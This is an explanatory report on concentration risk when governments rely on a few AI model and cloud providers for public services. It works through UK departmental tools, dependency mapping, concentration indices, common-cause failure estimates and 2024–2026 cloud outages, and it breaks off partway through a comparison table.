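# Concentration risk when governments hand core functions to one AI provider

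## What governments hand to AI providers, and what concentration risk means

Government departments use AI models to draft documents, summarise files, sort incoming post, answer questions from the public and pick out claims that look wrong. They usually rent these models, often through a cloud company, rather than train their own, and a few firms supply most of what they rent. *Concentration risk* is the risk that the failure of one supplier, or of something several suppliers share, stops or corrupts many functions at once. An outage, for example, could leave a benefits office without case summaries. A model can also fail while it is still running, as when a bad update makes it produce summaries that read well but are wrong.

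How much concentration risk matters depends on the function. A *core public function* is a task whose interruption quickly harms people or the state, such as paying benefits, collecting tax, policing borders or running defence systems. In November 2026, a cyber-attack forced systems offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. According to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026), people on universal credit (the main working-age benefit), pensions and disability payments still could not use the online services on the fourth day. DWP said regular payments were going out as normal, but some claimants reported missed or late money, and 600 civil servants moved over to answer phones. The episode helps show which functions are core, although it is not an example of concentration risk because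 no supplier failed. Paying claimants is plainly a core public function, while the website where they check their payments is less central.

### The layers of one tool

Work Hub is a DWP service where people looking for work can search for jobs, build a CV and ask an "AI work assistant" questions. It is part of a plan, set out on DWP's *jobs and careers service* roadmap page, for a combined jobs and careers service in England from October 2026. According to DWP's transparency record of 30 October 2026 (UK departments publish these records for their algorithmic tools), the assistant runs on Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock, a service that rents out models from several companies. The models are in accounts that DWP controls, according to its *Work Hub privacy policy*.

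So one chat window depends on at least three organisations. The *model provider* trains the model and controls access to it. The *cloud host* owns the data centres that run the model or the application. The *integrator* is the contractor that builds the public body's application on top of both. Work Hub also relies on a sign-in service that another part of government runs.

| Layer | Who fills it for Work Hub | How the assistant could stop here |
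|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | Anthropic retires the model version or stops offering it through Amazon |
| Cloud host | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Bedrock or a data centre fails, or AWS suspends the account |
| Integrator | DWP's own team, with AWS and the helpdesk firm DeskPro as partners | A faulty release breaks the application, or the people who understand it leave |
| Sign-in | Government Digital Service, through GOV.UK One Login | Users cannot reach their accounts |
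| Public body | DWP | DWP switches the assistant off, or loses its own systems |

Amazon appears in two of these rows because DWP's *Work Hub terms of use* name it among the partners that may build or support the tools. DWP's policy lists AWS and DeskPro, but not Anthropic, as the suppliers that handle personal information, which is consistent with the model running inside DWP's own accounts. That arrangement protects data but does much less to secure supply, because DWP rents the model and has no copy to keep if Anthropic or Amazon withdraws it. A government can also force a provider to restrict access. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that the US placed restrictions on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 and that British MPs cited them in a report the next month.

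GOV.UK Chat, a second tool, answers questions using the guidance on the government's main website. According to the October 2025 record from DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, it runs on a specific version of Claude Sonnet 4, also through Bedrock. Amazon also supplies the database, the search index, the message queue, the machines that run the application and a smaller model that turns text into numbers for searching. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, both Chat and Work Hub would stop producing answers on the same day. But a fault at one Amazon site might affect only one of them, because DWP hosts and processes Work Hub's data in the UK, while Chat, at the time of that record, reached its model through Amazon's Ireland region. A list of suppliers' names is therefore a poor guide to which tools would fail together, since two tools can share one point of failure but not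 another.

### Substitutability and lock-in

*Substitutability* is how quickly, and at what cost, a customer can replace a supplier's service with another that does the same job. *Lock-in* is the set of technical, contractual and staffing barriers that keep a customer from switching. GOV.UK Chat offers better public evidence on both than most government tools because its builders have written about their choices. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that the team built the system to take new models as they appear. The team also tested open-source models, chose on accuracy and speed, and regularly reviews its choice. On paper, this makes the system's models fairly easy to substitute.

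Switching Chat to a different model would mean testing it again. The team raised Chat's accuracy from 76% to 90%, partly through its own work and partly because the underlying models improved. To measure this, it scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand in one pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the next. It also counted 508 attempts to trick the system into giving improper answers, all of which the safeguards stopped. None of those figures would carry over to a different model. In the design that DSIT recorded, the language model is used to sort incoming questions, write the answers and help judge whether an answer is good enough to show, so replacing it would also change how answers are checked. An engineer could probably connect the application to another model within a day, but going by the pilots, it would take weeks to establish that the result was safe for the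 public. A department that needed to switch quickly would have to suspend the service or run it untested during that time.

Moving from one Claude version to the next is also a much smaller job than leaving Anthropic or Amazon. Leaving is harder still when the provider's staff help build the tools. According to DSIT's record, Anthropic provided advice and engineering support during Chat's development. Anthropic also says it is working with the department on a Claude-based GOV.UK assistant, whose first use is helping people find jobs. This help improves the tools, but it leaves some of the knowledge of how they work with a company that a department might one day need to leave.

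### Dominance, ordinary failure and concentration

Debate about governments' dependence on technology companies often confuses concentration risk with *market dominance*, a large firm's power to set prices and terms without losing customers. The British spending figures are relevant to both. The Next Web (2026), drawing on an analysis by the trade publication Computer Weekly, reported that 95% of central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies in 2023/24. The share rises to 99% of more than 1,100 organisations if software that runs on those companies' platforms is included. Major technology suppliers received £17.7 billion, of which £9.9 billion went to the big cloud companies or their resellers. The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, found that AWS and Microsoft hold entrenched market power, but settled for voluntary commitments.

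That finding concerns dominance, which is different from concentration risk. A dominant supplier poses little concentration risk if its customers can switch within hours, while a small firm with no market power can pose a great deal if every police force uses its product. The remedies also differ. Lower switching fees weaken dominance and help reduce concentration risk by making substitution cheaper, but they do nothing when the shared service is down. Spending is also a poor measure of exposure. A department may spend millions storing old files that nobody needs this month, and very little on the model that sorts its urgent post.

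Concentration risk also differs from ordinary supplier failure, in which a contractor goes bust or a system crashes, one service stops, and the rest of government keeps working and can help. In a hypothetical example, ten services each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, an average of 0.1 services are down per day, and all ten will almost certainly never fail on the same day (the chance is 1 in 10²⁰). If all ten instead rely on one supplier that fails on 1% of days, the average is the same, but all ten go down together three or four times a year.

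A fair objection is that big suppliers tend to be more reliable than small ones. If the shared supplier fails on only 0.2% of days, average disruption drops by four fifths, but all ten services still go down together about once every 500 days. Whether that is better overall depends on whether ten simultaneous failures do more than ten times the harm of one. For public services they probably do, because departments usually cope with a failure by borrowing staff. DWP could bring in 600 civil servants for its phone lines in November 2026, but ten departments with the same problem would be competing for those people.

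Many banks, insurers and payment firms had come to rely on the same few technology companies, and no single firm could see or control that shared exposure through its own contract. The UK and the EU therefore gave financial authorities the power to designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly.

### What is known about the present scale

There is no equivalent of the cloud figures for AI models. The closest is a freedom-of-information response from the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of UK government. Computer Weekly reported on 5 November 2026 that ten of the department's eleven AI tools ran on models from US companies. The department withheld its continuity plans, which would describe what happens to each tool's work if its model becomes unavailable.

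Ten of the eleven tools rely on US companies, but an outage at one company need not affect the others. All ten are exposed to US jurisdiction, however, so a decision in Washington could affect all of them. This still fits the definition of concentration risk, which covers things that several suppliers have in common, but it is a different exposure from ten tools running on a single model and needs a different remedy. Eleven tools in one department are also weak evidence about other departments.

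Nobody in government seems to know which models every department uses, and a minister told Parliament in November 2026 that there is no central tracking. The Ministry of Defence does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents either, and leaves individual staff to verify what a model has written, according to its response to another freedom-of-information request (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). DWP does check its suppliers, using contractual safeguards, procurement guidelines and security evidence that it keeps assessing throughout a contract, according to a minister's written answer of 2 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The minister did not mention continuity of supply, but this proves little because the question was about contacts with the government's digital and cyber-security bodies. However,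 this kind of assurance works contract by contract, so a department can vet its own supplier thoroughly without learning that other departments have chosen the same one.

The House of Commons science and technology committee called over-reliance on a few major technology providers an "unacceptable point of weakness", according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026).

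Other governments have bought on a larger scale. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that executive-branch agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for one dollar per agency for a year. It agreed a similar one-dollar deal with Anthropic that month. A government-wide deal at that price spreads a tool quickly, and an agency that has reorganised its work around the tool by the end of the year is in a weak position to negotiate the next price.

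### Tools that help, and tools a function needs

Government could lose most of these uses of AI without much harm. The important distinction is between tools that assist staff or the public and tools without which a government function would stop or go badly wrong.

Work Hub's assistant has an assisting role. DWP's terms exclude advice on benefits and disclaim liability if the service is unavailable, and a jobseeker who loses access can look for work elsewhere. GOV.UK Chat makes no decisions, and the ordinary search box is still available beside it. DWP is also testing a model that picks universal credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). This follows the department's general position. In July 2025, a minister said that DWP does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying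 a payment (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025).

Other DWP tools are closer to core functions. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* record describes two tools on AWS that scan about 25,000 documents a day. They label incoming post and produce a daily list of customers who may be vulnerable. Neither affects an award, but if they stopped, someone in distress might wait longer for a reply. Losing the tool that flags universal credit messages suggesting a risk of harm could have the same effect, but DWP lists no external supplier for it, so a model provider's withdrawal should not affect it. The department's telephone assistant is the closest to a core function. It points callers to other channels or passes them to a human agent, and it connects to the system that verifies their identity. DWP names the older keypad menus as an alternative.

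No core public function is publicly known to depend on any of these tools in a way that would let an outside model provider stop it. This finding deserves only moderate trust because it rests on departments' own descriptions, and the Cabinet Office withheld the documents most likely to change it.

A department could also become dependent on an AI tool without installing anything new. Its dependence is determined by whether it would still have spare staff, the old software and people who remember the manual procedure if the tool were gone. If a department buys a summariser to help its caseworkers and lets a third of them go over the next two years, the staff cuts have made it dependent on a tool that began as an aid.

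### An invented benefits agency

This section and later ones use an imaginary agency as an example. It receives 20,000 cases a day, each a new claim or a change in someone's circumstances. An integrator has built three tools for the agency, all running on the same model from one provider, through one cloud host. The *case summariser* condenses each file for a caseworker. The *claimant assistant* answers 30,000 questions a day from the public. The *fraud triage* tool scores every case and sends the most suspicious 2% (400 a day) to investigators before the agency pays any money.

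Before the agency adopted the summariser, it employed 1,250 caseworkers, who each closed 16 cases a day. It now employs 800, who each close 25 with the summariser, so the agency still closes 20,000 cases on an ordinary day.

Then the model becomes unavailable. The 800 caseworkers go back to closing at most 16 cases each a day, or 12,800 in total. The backlog grows by 7,200 cases a day and reaches 36,000 after a working week. When the model returns, the agency can again close 20,000 cases a day, but that only matches new arrivals, so the backlog stays at 36,000 until managers arrange overtime or extra staff. The claimant assistant is also down during the outage. If a third of its users phone instead, an office that is already behind gets 10,000 extra calls a day, many from people asking why their money is late. Without fraud scores, managers have to decide each morning whether to pay the day's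 finished cases unchecked or hold them all.

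## Measuring dependence and the chance that backups fail together

The managers of the hypothetical benefits agency could predict their backlog because they knew which tools had stopped and how many cases staff could close by hand. A real department has to collect those facts before anything goes wrong and record them in a form that other departments can combine with their own data.

### Mapping from the function down

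A *dependency map* lists what each function needs to keep running. It starts with functions, such as deciding new claims, because a list of contracts shows only what a department buys directly. The cloud figures from The Next Web give an idea of what such a list misses. The gap between the 95% and 99% means that roughly four public bodies in every hundred depended on the big cloud companies only through other firms' software.

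The next step is to trace each function through its layers: the tool, the integrator, the model and its version, the cloud host and region, the sign-in service, and the country whose government can give orders to the supplier. An entry listing only "Amazon" would not show that GOV.UK Chat and Work Hub use different regions.

A map of AI computing capacity needs separate entries for where the machines are and who controls them. *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*, from the Oxford Martin School, reports that the UK hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1%. A map that recorded only location would overstate the capacity under UK control by a factor of about forty.

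The last step is to record substitutes. For each function, the map names what would take over, how long the change would take and what the substitute itself depends on. The invented agency's map might look like this:

| Function | Tool | Substitute | Time to switch | What the substitute depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide claims | Case summariser | Caseworkers read the whole file | Same day, at 12,800 cases a day instead of 20,000 | All 800 caseworkers |
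| Answer claimants | Claimant assistant | Phone lines | Same day, with 10,000 extra calls | Staff borrowed from casework |
| Stop fraudulent payments | Fraud triage | A second provider's model | Three weeks of testing | The same cloud host |

The last column shows most of the problems. The second provider's model would help if the present provider withdrew, but not if the cloud host failed. The two manual substitutes look independent of any supplier, and either would work on its own, but the agency is relying on the same staff for both. If the extra calls take six minutes each, answering them would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 143 people working seven hours each. Moving those people from casework would mean nearly 2,300 fewer cases processed a day, so the backlog would grow by about 9,500 a day instead of 7,200.

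Each department can list its own dependencies, but someone has to compare the lists to find the dependencies they share. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law reached a similar view after running a tabletop exercise on the Australian government's IT with the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. It recommended that the Department of Home Affairs consider directing every government entity to assess and report its concentration risks, building on a technology inventory that a government directive already requires. It also recommended that Home Affairs check whether it can see the critical IT behind nationally significant systems, and use its legal powers if it cannot.

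The tabletop exercise is weak evidence about how often failures spread through a government, because the organisers chose the scenario. The recommendation still holds, because no single body can find the overlaps from its own contracts. A combined map would also show attackers the best targets, so governments should still draw it but restrict who can read it. Britain would first have to find out which AI models its departments use, because it has no central record of them.

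### The concentration index

Once the layers are mapped, an analyst can measure how concentrated each one is, usually with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which competition authorities use to judge mergers. The analyst squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares. A layer with one supplier scores 10,000, and a layer with many small suppliers scores close to zero. Squaring gives large shares disproportionate weight, so a 70% share contributes 4,900 points while a 30% share contributes 900.

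A department might have ten AI tools, each built by a different integrator. Seven use model A, three use model B, and all ten run on one cloud host.

| Layer | Shares | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrator | Ten at 10% | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
| Model | 70% and 30% | 70² + 30² | 5,800 |
| Cloud host | 100% | 100² | 10,000 |

Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. For this department, the result is ten for integrators, about 1.7 for models and one for hosts. An official who looked only at the integration contracts would see a healthy spread of suppliers and miss the concentration in models and hosting.

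The same calculation can measure exposure to one country's decisions. Ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools run on models from US companies, which gives a score of about 8,350. The score by model provider could be much lower.

An index for one layer doesn't measure dependence on a shared layer below it. The model-layer score of 5,800 reflects that seven of the ten tools use model A. The other three would keep working if the provider withdrew model A, but all ten would stop working if their shared cloud host failed.

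The index also treats every tool as equally important, so one that drafts press releases counts as much as one that pays pensions. Weighting the shares by volume only partly fixes this, because many cases can depend on a tool that handles few. The invented agency's fraud triage sends only 400 cases a day to investigators, but without it managers don't know which of the other 19,600 are safe to pay. The index leaves out switching time as well, so a department with a single host scores 10,000 whether it could switch in an hour or would need a year.

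The score can also improve without any tool gaining a backup. If ten tools all run on model A, moving three to model B cuts the score from 10,000 to 5,800. Fewer tools then fail on the same day, which helps when departments cope with outages by borrowing each other's staff. But each tool still relies on a single provider and is down as often as before.

Borrowing a threshold from competition law would be a mistake. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, but that threshold reflects concern about pricing power and has no obvious bearing on outages. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to finance since January 2025, has its own numerical criteria for choosing which suppliers to oversee. The index is most useful for comparing layers, since a jump from 1,000 at one layer to 10,000 at another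 helps an analyst decide which layer to examine.

### How often two providers fail together

How well a second provider protects a tool depends on what the two providers share. Reliability engineers have long faced this problem with backup pumps and generators, and they have a standard model for it, the *beta-factor model*, which uses two quantities. *U* is unavailability, the fraction of time that one provider is down. *b* is the share of that downtime caused by *common-cause failures*, single events that disable a service and its backup together, such as the loss of a network that both use.

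Common causes take both providers down for a fraction bU of the time, and the backup is no help then. The remaining downtime, (1 − b)U, is each provider's own trouble. If those troubles strike independently, they overlap for a fraction (1 − b)U × (1 − b)U of the time. Adding the two parts gives the downtime of the pair:

bU + ((1 − b)U)²

This is an approximation, since it counts twice the very rare moments when a common cause and two separate failures coincide.

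Suppose each provider is down 0.5% of the time, or 43.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If the two providers fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5% of 0.5% of the year, which is 0.22 hours or about 13 minutes. If 10% of each provider's downtime comes from failures that affect both, they are down together for 4.38 hours because of shared failures and another 0.18 hours by coincidence, for a total of about 4.6 hours.

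| Share of failures common to both (b) | Hours a year with both providers down |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 100% | 43.8 |

When b is 10%, a second provider is still worth having because it removes about nine tenths of the downtime. But a department that had planned for 13 minutes of downtime would face about twenty times that. A third provider exposed to the same common causes would save only around eleven minutes a year. Cutting b from 10% to 5% would save more than two hours, so spending money on separating two providers can reduce downtime far more than spending it on a third.

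The formula assumes that both providers are equally reliable and that every failure is either wholly shared or wholly separate. In practice, one provider's failure can cause another's within hours. When a large provider goes down, its customers may rush to its rivals and overload them.

The formula also assumes that the tool switches to its backup instantly and works just as well there. Suppose the 43.8 hours come as ten equal outages, nine of which affect only the main provider, and staff need an hour each time to notice the fault and switch. That adds nine hours of downtime a year, about twice what the formula gives for the pair. Checking a new model for a tool like GOV.UK Chat would probably take weeks, so a second provider is a backup only if the department has checked its model in advance. The formula covers only outages, so it leaves out cases where both models give wrong answers.

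An annual average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts. An average of 4.6 hours a year could mean a 4.6-hour outage every year, which most claimants would never notice, or a single 46-hour outage every decade.

### Why the shared fraction is hard to estimate

The result of that calculation depends on b, and nobody has a good estimate of b for AI services. Joint failures are rare, so a short record may not contain any. If two providers have shared outages at random, averaging one a year, there is a 37% chance that a given year has none. After such a year, a department might conclude that its providers fail independently when b is 10%.

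Engineers who study pumps can pool decades of data on nearly identical machines, but AI providers replace their models within months and can move them between data centres, which makes longer records less useful. Customers also rarely know everything a provider's service depends on, so when two providers go down in the same hour, an outsider may be unable to tell a common cause from coincidence. And b describes a pair of services rather than a single provider. Two models rented through one cloud host will share more failures than the same two models on separate hosts, so a value measured for one arrangement does not apply to another.

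Outage records can narrow down the technical part of b, but they help little with government orders, which may matter more. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, from informationmatters, reports that decisions in Washington withheld and then restored access to the most capable US models twice in about a month in the summer of 2026, for eighteen days in Anthropic's case and twelve in OpenAI's. Neither episode is a clear example of a double failure. OpenAI's was a delay to a general release, so it probably did not interrupt any public service, and the Anthropic order covered only the company's two most advanced models.

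But a future order that stopped all access to two American providers for eighteen days would cause 432 hours of downtime, nearly as much as one provider in the example would ordinarily have in ten years. Even if such an order came only once a century, it would add about 4.3 hours to the pair's yearly average and almost double it. Two episodes in one summer are too few to tell whether the true rate is once a century or once every five years. At once every five years, the order would add 86 hours a year, far more than the technical failures would.

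So an estimate of b from outage records alone is probably too low for any pair of providers under one government. Adding a provider from another country would remove this common cause, provided its cloud host was outside the same government's reach, but adding a third American provider would not.

### What losing access would cost

Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that in August 2026 the Cabinet Office told the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade to urgently assess what would happen if British consumers and businesses lost access to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The review is examining what firms lose if they go even a few weeks without a new model that their competitors elsewhere are using. It is also examining whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British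 systems before anyone patches them. The government expected an answer within weeks but does not appear to have published one by early December.

Even a published answer might be of limited use to a benefits office. The review, as reported, concerns firms and consumers, and it concentrates on access to the newest models. That focus is too narrow for a public service, because one that runs well on last year's model can still be in serious trouble if that model becomes unavailable.

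The nearest official figure measures AI's potential economic benefit rather than dependence on a provider. In a parliamentary answer of 26 October 2026, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that AI adoption and data investment could add the equivalent of £55–140 billion to the UK's gross value added, a measure of economic output, in 2030. The central estimate for adoption is £120 billion. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain". They are far below the £400 billion that the government had earlier taken from a report commissioned by Google.

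The cost of an 18-day interruption could be far above or below £5.9 billion, which is 18 days' worth of the estimated £120 billion annual gain. That figure is too high if firms can fall back on older models or a rival's, as many could. It is too low if organisations have reorganised around AI and can't go back to their old ways of working. An estimate of the gain also can't be used to predict what an outage would disrupt. For example, the invented agency's summariser saved it the salaries of 450 caseworkers, but an outage would make 7,200 cases late each day.

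### Why a cost does not set a limit

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, has asked how an acceptable level of dependence is defined. Even if done well, the department's costing can't determine what level is acceptable.

Suppose that losing access for a month would cost £5 billion, and that a *fallback* (another model, simpler software or manual work that keeps services running) would prevent the whole loss for £200 million a year. If the chance of losing access is one in ten each year, the expected loss is £500 million a year and the fallback is well worth the money. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is £50 million a year and the fallback looks like poor value. The estimate gives only the size of the loss, so the government also needs to know how likely the loss is, what a fallback would cost and how much of the loss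 it would really prevent.

A 2026 white paper from the University of Surrey recommends recording the loss of frontier AI access on national risk registers and in procurement terms. This would fill part of the gap, because Britain's register gives each risk a likelihood as well as an impact. The likelihood would be largely a guess, for the same reason that b is, but officials would at least have to record it where others could dispute it.

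Even with reliable probabilities, a government would still have to consider who bears the loss. A £5 billion loss spread across every company in the country is an unwelcome cost, but a far smaller sum paid late to people with no savings means they miss their rent. Adding up expected losses gives every pound the same weight, and a government that pays benefits has good reason to give more weight to losses that fall on people with no savings.

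Some critics would set the limit on dependence very low for every government use of AI. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) sets out the case that the UK cannot rely on allies and should fix funding for start-ups and build more of the full technology stack itself. The UK has sovereign control of only about 0.1% of the world's AI computing capacity, so doing this for every government use would be slow and very expensive. The argument is much stronger for core public functions alone.

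A limit for each function is also easier to define. Financial regulators ask firms to set an *impact tolerance*, the longest or largest disruption to a service that the firm has decided it can accept. The invented agency could decide that no claimant should wait more than three extra working days. At its normal rate of 20,000 cases a day, that limit is a backlog of 60,000 cases. If the summariser were down and the backlog grew by 7,200 cases a day, the agency would pass its limit on the ninth working day.

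The choice of three days is political, and another minister might choose five. Once the limit is set, others can check whether the agency's dependence is acceptable. An outage of 4.6 hours is well within the limit. An eighteen-day withdrawal would include at least twelve working days and leave 86,400 cases waiting, which is more than four days' work. The agency would therefore need either more caseworkers or a second model that it had already tested.

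## What cloud and software outages did to public services

Three outages in 2024 and 2025, each caused by a fault at one company (CrowdStrike, AWS or Microsoft), interrupted public services in Britain and the United States within hours. None of the faults came from an attack, and all three companies later explained in detail what had gone wrong. Government AI tools run on the same kinds of cloud service and receive the same kinds of automatic update, so these explanations are a good guide to how the tools could fail.

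### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Falcon, CrowdStrike's security software, runs deep inside Windows to monitor everything a computer does. A fault at that level crashes the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files describing new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it did not release these files in stages, and customers had no comparable control over them.

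At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file with a rule that checked 21 values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces this mismatch to a version released in February. Earlier files and the company's tests accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never read it. The July file required a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. The tool that checks files before release missed the error because it was also built for 21 values.

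CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had been switched off, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

CrowdStrike's update hit less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike's Update* (2024), but some were used for important work. The Social Security Administration, which pays US pensions and disability benefits, closed all its offices that Friday, FedScoop reported. Its phone lines stayed open, and it planned to reopen the offices on Monday, according to Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage*.

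When dispatch computers failed in Phoenix and Portland, people could still reach 911, and staff took down the details by hand. Middletown, Ohio, temporarily lost a core public function, because its police could not receive 911 calls at all and had to publish other numbers.

### AWS, 20 October 2025

DynamoDB is a database that AWS rents to customers and uses to run many of its own services. Other programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. In the Northern Virginia region, AWS ran three copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses, each in a separate group of data centres, so updates would continue if one failed.

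At 7:48 am London time on 20 October (late on 19 October in the Pacific-time logs), an unusually slow copy of the automation in Virginia wrote an old set of addresses over a newer one. A second copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that one. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, this left the database with no address, and the automation could not repair the record.

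Engineers restored the address in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. AWS manages its physical servers through short leases that it has to keep renewing, and many had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the management system tried to renew them all, which took so long that the renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

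New servers then started without working network connections because another system had its own backlog. Automatic health checks on some of these servers alternated between failing and passing, which took usable capacity out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. Servers that were running before the fault stayed healthy, so the outage was worst for services that needed the database, new servers or the affected network equipment.

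In Britain the failure covered the whole working day. It affected the Home Office, the vehicle licensing agency DVLA, the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority HMRC, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Amazon Web Services* (2025). *What does the AWS outage mean for Making Tax Digital?* (Scott, 2025) reported that from about 9:30 am, people who tried to log in to the Government Gateway to file a tax return or check their details got an error message. The minister did not say how long each department was affected or whether the failure delayed any payments, and the government did not yet know the cost.

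### Azure, 29 October 2025

Nine days later, Microsoft's failure began in Azure Front Door, which receives public requests to customers' websites at more than 200 locations around the world and passes them on to the right application. Every location holds the settings of every customer, so a change by one customer reaches the whole network.

Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Microsoft's review of the outage. According to the review, a series of valid changes to customers' settings at 15:35 UTC, handled by two different versions of Microsoft's software, produced data that the sites could not process safely. Most sites had the data by 15:39. The first crashes came at 15:41, and by 15:45 they had spread to sites worldwide.

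Microsoft keeps a "last known good" copy of all settings to undo bad changes. But the new data had passed every check before anything crashed, so the system had already saved it in that copy. Engineers removed the bad settings by hand and began sending out the corrected copy at 17:40. Each site then had to reload hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took around four and a half hours (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). Microsoft brought traffic back gradually to avoid overloading the first sites to recover, and declared the problem over at 00:05, more than eight hours after it began.

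The outage disrupted online services in several UK departments, which restored them within hours, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025). It also halted voting in the Scottish Parliament at 4:30 pm, half an hour after members began voting on more than 400 amendments to a land reform bill, as Claridge (2025) reported in *Scottish Parliament's voting suspended after Microsoft outage*. The Scottish Parliament's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2025) list eleven further items that members did not reach, including the next fortnight's timetable and several sets of regulations. The minutes cite "a significant technical disruption" but do not name Microsoft.

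### How small faults spread so far

Few of the people who lost a service would have known about the component that failed. As a precaution, AWS ran three copies of the program that managed its addresses, but all three wrote to the same record, which remained a shared weak point. Running several copies also made this fault possible, because one copy overwrote another's work.

Releasing changes in stages is the usual protection against a bad update. CrowdStrike did not do this for its small files until after the outage. Microsoft did, but it waited only about a minute between stages, and the crash took about five minutes to appear. Microsoft has since added stages and longer waits, which at first stretched a worldwide release from 5–10 minutes to about 45. Slower releases also delay new blocking rules, which a customer under attack wants everywhere at once. AI providers face a similar trade-off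 when they update a model, and a health check for crashes will not detect that the model's answers have become worse.

AWS's recovery also took longer because some of its internal repair tools had failed and had to be restored first. Its customer support site moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate users for nearly three hours. During the Azure failure, some customers could not open a support case online or by phone. Departments should therefore keep their instructions for switching to a fallback somewhere they can reach when their main supplier is down.

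Many customers may not have known they were exposed. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), Viscount Stansgate asked whether the operators of affected British sites knew they depended on a region in the United States. The minister, Lord Leong, replied that most businesses and the government knew AWS had a large market share, which did not answer the question. A department can know that it uses AWS without knowing that a log-in step in one of its services goes through Virginia. Some exposure may also have been indirect, because the government found that the outage had affected suppliers as well as departments.

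The government believed that up to 60% of its systems ran on cloud platforms, mostly those of AWS, Microsoft and Google, but could not give a detailed split between them, according to PublicTechnology. In the United States, the federal cyber-security agency chose CrowdStrike in 2021 to help protect civilian agencies' networks. This was a reasonable way to raise security across government, but it also gave many agencies the same point of failure.

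### Outages of AI services

AI services have the same weaknesses. On 29 September 2026, customers using Microsoft's Sweden Central region had intermittent errors and delays for almost six hours, from 10:03 to 15:58 UTC. The problem affected Azure OpenAI, which supplies OpenAI's models, as well as Microsoft's wider model catalogue, AI agent service and other AI tools.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) traces the failure to a planned software release during the region's busiest hours. The release cleared a store of recently used account information, so the service had to look it up again for a large number of requests. Traffic to the system that held the information rose to about 20 times its normal level. Machines that could no longer reach the database failed their health checks and restarted automatically, which left fewer machines to handle the load. Adding capacity barely helped,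 and service began to recover only when engineers changed the health check, more than five and a half hours after the trouble started.

The models themselves did not cause the outage, so any department that rented two makers' models through Sweden Central would have lost both to the same failure. Microsoft did not name the affected customers, so its account does not show whether a public service stopped.

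A second, broader Azure failure the next evening started outside the AI services. Microsoft had paused updates to some of its network equipment. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time and overloaded the systems that managed them. Over five and three quarter hours, the failure affected at least 33 regions, including UK South. Some customers temporarily lost the private connection between their networks and Azure. A department that lost this connection could not have used it to reach its AI tools, even if the model was working.

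When asked after the AWS outage how it would cope with a major internet outage, HMRC said that most of its core systems would keep working because private links connect its offices to its hosted services. These links help when the public internet fails, but they help much less when the fault is inside the cloud provider, as it was at AWS, or in the equipment at the end of the link. HMRC also has manual fallbacks for some public services, which protect better against a cloud failure if staff still know how to use them.

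### Would several regions or several clouds have helped?

After AWS published its analysis, engineers debated whether to add redundancy, spread services over several regions or leave the public cloud, according to InfoQ (2025). The usual advice is to run a service in at least two regions of one cloud or, for more protection, on two clouds, but how well this would have worked depends on the failure.

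| Failure | A second region | A second cloud |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No help if its machines ran Falcon on Windows | No help if its machines ran Falcon on Windows |
| AWS, October 2025 | Enough for most services, with some sign-in problems | Enough, if nothing in the service still needed Virginia |
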